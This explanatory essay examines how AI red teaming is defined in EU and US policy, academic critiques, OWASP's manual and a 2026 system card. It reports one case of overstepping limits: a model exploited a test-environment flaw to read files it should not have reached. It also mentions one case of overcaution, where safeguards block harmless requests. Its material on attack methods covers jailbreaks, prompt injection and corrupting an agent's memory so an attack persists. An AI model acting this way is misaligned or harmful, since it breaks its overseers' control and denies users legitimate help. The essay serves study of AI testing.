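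The bias questionnaire is a model evaluation but not an adversarial one, since its fixed questions are not designed to make the model fail. It would help to satisfy Article 55 only if the bias amounted to a systemic risk. It could, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, but those effects must be significant and arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bias is not one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

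The novice test is also a model evaluation. The code calls this kind of evaluation a human uplift study and lists it separately from red teaming. If the testers first had to jailbreak the model, that part of the work would be adversarial.

Executive Order 14110 counted three of these tests as red teaming, but the Act's term "adversarial testing" fits only the first. The narrower term makes little difference to what the EU can require, because the Act's duty to evaluate is broad enough to include the questionnaire and the novice test. It also closes a gap in the US order, because a company cannot present an easy questionnaire as adversarial testing.

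### Whether the Act should define it

The best reason to leave red teaming undefined is that the methods change faster than the law. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues had human teams in mind, but developers now also use AI models to attack other models at a scale no human team could match. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, so a definition that listed the techniques of 2021 would have been out of date before the Act came into force. The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" avoids this problem because the standard rises as testers improve.

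A company that faces a fine needs to know what the law requires, and officials need a way to check whether it has complied. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found no agreed terminology or set of methods for evaluating the large models on which other products depend. *Red teaming for GenAI harms*, a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reported no clear consensus on how to conduct red teaming, what skills it takes or what it should produce, and noted that this makes it hard for regulators to decide when to rely on it. Where experts disagree this much, "state of the art" is a weak standard, because two companies could do very different amounts of testing and both claim to meet it.

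DORA weakens the argument that red-teaming methods change too quickly to define in law. Its definition specifies the target and the kind of adversary but no techniques, which leaves the red team to copy whatever real attackers are doing at the time. A similar rule for AI could require testers to state whom they are imitating, guarantee them a minimum amount of time and access, and require someone outside the company to approve the plan. These requirements would still apply when new kinds of jailbreak appeared.

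The rule would be more useful if it applied to "adversarial testing" rather than "red teaming", because Article 55 makes only the first compulsory. The code already contains much of the rule for the companies that signed. The Commission has to judge the others case by case, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means.

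## The complaint that the term covers everything

In August 2023, two months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, signed up for the Generative AI Red Team competition, which the White House co-hosted. The goal was to make eight large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, misbehave. For example, players had to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

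CSET questioned the name because the contestants only had to type prompts and did not break into anything. Following other experts, it thought the contest was closer to stress testing, or pushing software to its limits to see where it fails. Some challenges had no attacker even in theory. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) describe players typing innocent prompts to imitate ordinary users who stumble into harm. They also report a discussion in the closing remarks about why the exercise should not be called red teaming at all. They and CSET still thought the contest worthwhile because it let the public try something companies usually did in private.

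### Six exercises and 104 papers

While the argument at DEF CON concerned one event, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at the whole field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They studied public accounts of six exercises: the DEF CON contest and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, campaign groups and individuals sent to NIST about the guidelines Biden's order required. They found no agreement on what red teaming was, and that practice differed in four main ways.

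| | What varied |
|---|---|
| Purpose | From a specific threat, such as a risk to national security, to any "harmful" behaviour |
| Object | Which version of a model, at what stage of its life, with or without its safeguards |
| Setting | Who did the testing, with what time, access and methods |
| Consequences | What the developer reported, to whom, and what it fixed |

There were three kinds of team. Some developers picked experts in subjects such as national security, medicine or law, and sometimes gave them a version of the model without its safeguards. Others used crowds, either paid workers from online platforms or people at a live event, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. A few used language models to attack other language models. Two developers mentioned six or seven months of red teaming before release.

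The choice of team affected the findings. Crowdworkers who were short of time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder kinds could go untested. Automated attackers relied on software that recognised only the types of offensive reply in its training data.

All six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is good evidence that red teaming is useful. No developer withheld its model as a result. Developers published specific examples of the harmful output in only three cases, and they released the full set, of 38,961 attacks, in only one. Some had a reason not to publish, since examples that bear on national security could help an attacker.

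The literature survey is weaker evidence of confusion than the six cases. Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", so some of the variety they found comes from their own search terms. The survey is better evidence of what researchers prioritize. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with failures that nobody would defend, such as leaking private data.

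They conclude that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea", a loose name for many ways of finding and reducing harm, and that companies may use it well in private. But they argue that offering red teaming, as publicly defined, as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display of protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

### Too broad to regulate by

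Critics of the term make at least three complaints, often without distinguishing them. Feffer and colleagues complain that the term is too vague to use in a rule. Biden's order did not specify which risks red teaming should catch, who should take part, what resources they should have or how they should report.

Companies agreed that the term was vague. Google told NIST that people often used it "as a catch-all" and that this was "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, asked for aligned definitions. OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole product built around it.

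Despite this agreement, organizations disagreed about who should do the testing. Google wanted flexible guidelines, with outside red teams required only "where necessary and technologically feasible". Mozilla pressed for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted red teams to include people representative of the product's expected users. A precise definition could therefore strengthen or narrow a rule, depending on who wrote it.

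CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop of officials, academics and companies, noted that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, and that they also mistake a plan to "red-team this AI model for safety" for a promise that the model will be safe. One of its suggestions was to test a model's safeguards by running the same exercise with and without them and comparing the results. Most participants at least agreed that red teaming uses adversarial methods, but CSET noted that some practitioners disagree.

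### Too narrow to find the real failures

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint, that AI red teams focus too much on flaws in individual models and too little on the organisations, software and users around them. They propose red teaming at two levels, the model and the whole system. The system level covers seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement.

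At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Later it would ask where the data came from, whether staff would notice if performance slowly declined, and what happens to stored records when the system is shut down. Lawyers and managers could do much of this work. AI companies mostly test finished products, which is too late for such questions.

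Majumdar and colleagues call this a return to red teaming's original intent as critical thinking, and cite the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth and the Israeli devil's advocates. Red teaming does have this meaning, but it isn't the original one, since RAND's red teams were playing the Soviet Union four decades before the school opened. A red team that reviews the business case, the data and the monitoring also does work that auditors and risk managers already do, so this proposal would make the term even harder to use in regulation.

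The critics make a stronger case about what gets tested than about history. CSET gives the example of a model that might help criminals attack a computer network. The danger depends on the model, the criminals' skill and the network they choose, and testers who examine only the model learn nothing about the network.

### The missing security discipline

A third group of critics wants AI red teams to behave more like those in computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which shares three writers with the 2024 survey, makes this case. It calls adversary emulation, the imitation of a realistic attacker, "the defining feature of red-teaming". Attackers will exploit a weakness in either the model or the ordinary software around it, so a team that tests only one of them is not imitating an attacker.

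Sinha and colleagues support their argument with a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an engagement, a scan for weaknesses or an attack on conventional software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. They say AI red teams also lack four things that security teams developed over decades: formal rules of engagement, structured threat models, shared tools, and an agreed procedure for telling a system's owner about a flaw before making it public.

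Published papers may understate what companies do. CSET noted in 2023 that Google had described red team attacks that went well beyond prompts, including attempts to copy a model. CSET proposed adding security threats, such as model theft, to AI red teaming while keeping the safety tests.

This complaint is easy to confuse with Majumdar and colleagues', because both papers call for tests of whole systems. But *From Firewalls to Frontiers* relies on the older meaning of red teaming as playing the enemy, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* relies on another older meaning, arguing against one's own side. Suppose a hospital holds a meeting to challenge its plan for a diagnostic chatbot. Majumdar and colleagues would count the meeting as red teaming if it were well run, but Sinha and colleagues would not, because nobody attacks anything. Telling AI companies to return to the older meaning would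 therefore not settle what counts as red teaming.

The four sample tests are also classified differently under the two views. Sinha and colleagues would sort them much as the CNSSI security definition does, but would also count the jailbreak hunt if the testers copy a plausible attacker and try the surrounding software. Majumdar and colleagues would probably class the questionnaire as ordinary testing, which they want done alongside red teaming. They might find more to challenge in the developer's choice of groups to ask about.

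### Failures without an attacker

The main reply to the security critics is that AI can do harm when nobody has attacked it. A chatbot can give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice while the company's network is secure. Sinha and colleagues accept much of this. They note that models fail in ways nobody predicted, that engineers often cannot explain why, and that many known weaknesses have no fix. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, might act against its developer's intentions, which would make the software the adversary. They advise security teams to consult psychologists about harm to users and virologists about weapons.

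They also report the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that applying cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They answer that attackers ignore the distinction and take the easiest route. This is convincing for attacks, but it does not address the case of the teenager, who is not attacking anything.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, also think it is a mistake to import a precise definition from another field. In December 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed 28 people who made language models misbehave, including professors, a penetration tester and a cannabis farm's inventory manager. From the interviews, they defined the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual. Many interviewees took part out of curiosity or for fun. The definition describes early jailbreakers well, but researchers had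 already begun to automate the work. In Feffer and colleagues' survey, 42 papers combined human effort with AI, and only 20 relied on people alone.

A broad term can also bring in people whom a security team would never hire, but it does not guarantee that they come. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of them had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the departments that police online platforms.

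### The people who do the work

Gillespie and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, are more interested in two things that any definition can hide than in finding the right definition. One is a value judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as harmful before testers can look for harmful output, and companies rarely explain how they decide. Social media companies faced a similar judgement when they began to moderate posts. They relied at first on their own engineers, who often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced.

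The other issue is labour. A salaried security specialist, a volunteer at DEF CON and a crowdworker told to make a chatbot "behave badly" may all be red-teaming, but under very different working conditions. Employees may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about what they find. Crowdworkers have less job security. Reading hateful or violent text for hours can harm anyone. The essay is based on its writers' earlier research on similar work and reports no new study of red teams.

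Interview studies supply some of the missing evidence. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Two testers at outsourcing firms saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers, looking for flaws in networks and systems. Staff inside technology companies more often described judging how a system responded, and a risk management expert compared the job to content moderation. Some worked as both red team and blue team, attacking a product in the morning and proposing fixes later in the day. One contractor recalled managers angrily ordering his team to stop its attacks because "they want the blue team to win."

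The sample is small, and more than half of those interviewed had under a year's experience. Ren and colleagues also excluded two people who red-teamed AI for textile factories because their work did not concern harm to users, which partly settled the definition in advance. Still, the split they found resembles the one in the literature. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use sets of hostile prompts. They found that practitioners' disciplines influenced whether they saw red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Once testers reuse a fixed set of prompts and count the failures, their work has much in common with the bias questionnaire.

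### OWASP's attempt to combine them

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has tried to keep the term's broad scope while restoring rigor to the practice. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, covers security, safety and robustness (how well a system holds up under unusual or hostile conditions). It applies to models, applications, interfaces that handle images or sound, and AI agents. Its method has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points an attacker could reach, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

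Most of these phases come from cybersecurity. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained how a draft of the manual adapted them. Planning includes rules of engagement. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. Reports include measures such as the share of attacks that succeed, and defenders reuse successful attacks to check later versions.

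This answers much of *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, and the coverage of applications and agents answers part of Majumdar and colleagues' complaint. The method suits a jailbreak hunt or an intrusion but is a poor fit for the bias questionnaire, where there is nothing to reconnoitre or exploit. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, the page for the project behind the manual, still lists bias among its subjects. The manual and the specification that ISO is preparing are both voluntary, and a regulator cannot use either to determine how much testing is enough.

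### Five questions for a system card

Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions apply whatever the developer calls its tests, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. This one, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages, and its headings divide the tests as follows.

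| Anthropic's term | Kinds of test |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Outsiders' attacks by prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read |
| Robustness testing | Internal and external tests of the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks |
| Evaluation | Chemical and biological risks, autonomy, cyber capabilities, harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
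| Assessment or audit | Whether the model behaves as its developer intends; the model's own welfare |

None of the four sample tests appears under red teaming. The bias questionnaire and the novice test would be evaluations. The jailbreak hunt would best fit robustness testing, and no heading covers an intrusion into the company's own computers. Prompt injection is close to the security meaning of red teaming, because an outsider tries to turn someone else's system against its user.

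Usage of the term varies, even within one company. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had a heading for "expert red teaming" among its biological evaluations. The September card has "human-run evaluations" in the corresponding place. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra uses "automated red-teaming" for tests in which OpenAI's own attacking systems try to jailbreak the model. Readers therefore learn little about a test from the label, and would learn more from the answers to five of Feffer and colleagues' questions.

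Fable 5.1, which is for the public, and Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic promises to state which one each section concerns. It also used a "helpful-only" version trained without safeguards. The introduction describes Mythos as having relaxed safeguards in one place and none in another, and this inconsistency matters to anyone judging a test of the model's refusals.

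The threats are most clearly defined for chemical and biological weapons. One is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. The other is a group that wants to make a new weapon but lacks the rare experts it would need. These are proper threat models, although the tests built on them count as evaluations.

Anthropic staff ran most of the tests. Outside evaluators received versions of the model trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both. One of these evaluators, METR, a research group that tests advanced models, examined whether the model could speed up AI research.

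Anthropic's measure of success varies between tests. For weapons, it set thresholds and judged that the model could meaningfully help people with basic training but could not replace rare experts, though it admitted some uncertainty. For jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", which is a weaker kind of result because failed attacks prove little.

The published card includes results unfavourable to Anthropic. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a misbehaving model from "very low" to "low". It still released the model, as the developers had in all six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined, and kept Fable's cyber safeguards strict enough to block some harmless requests.
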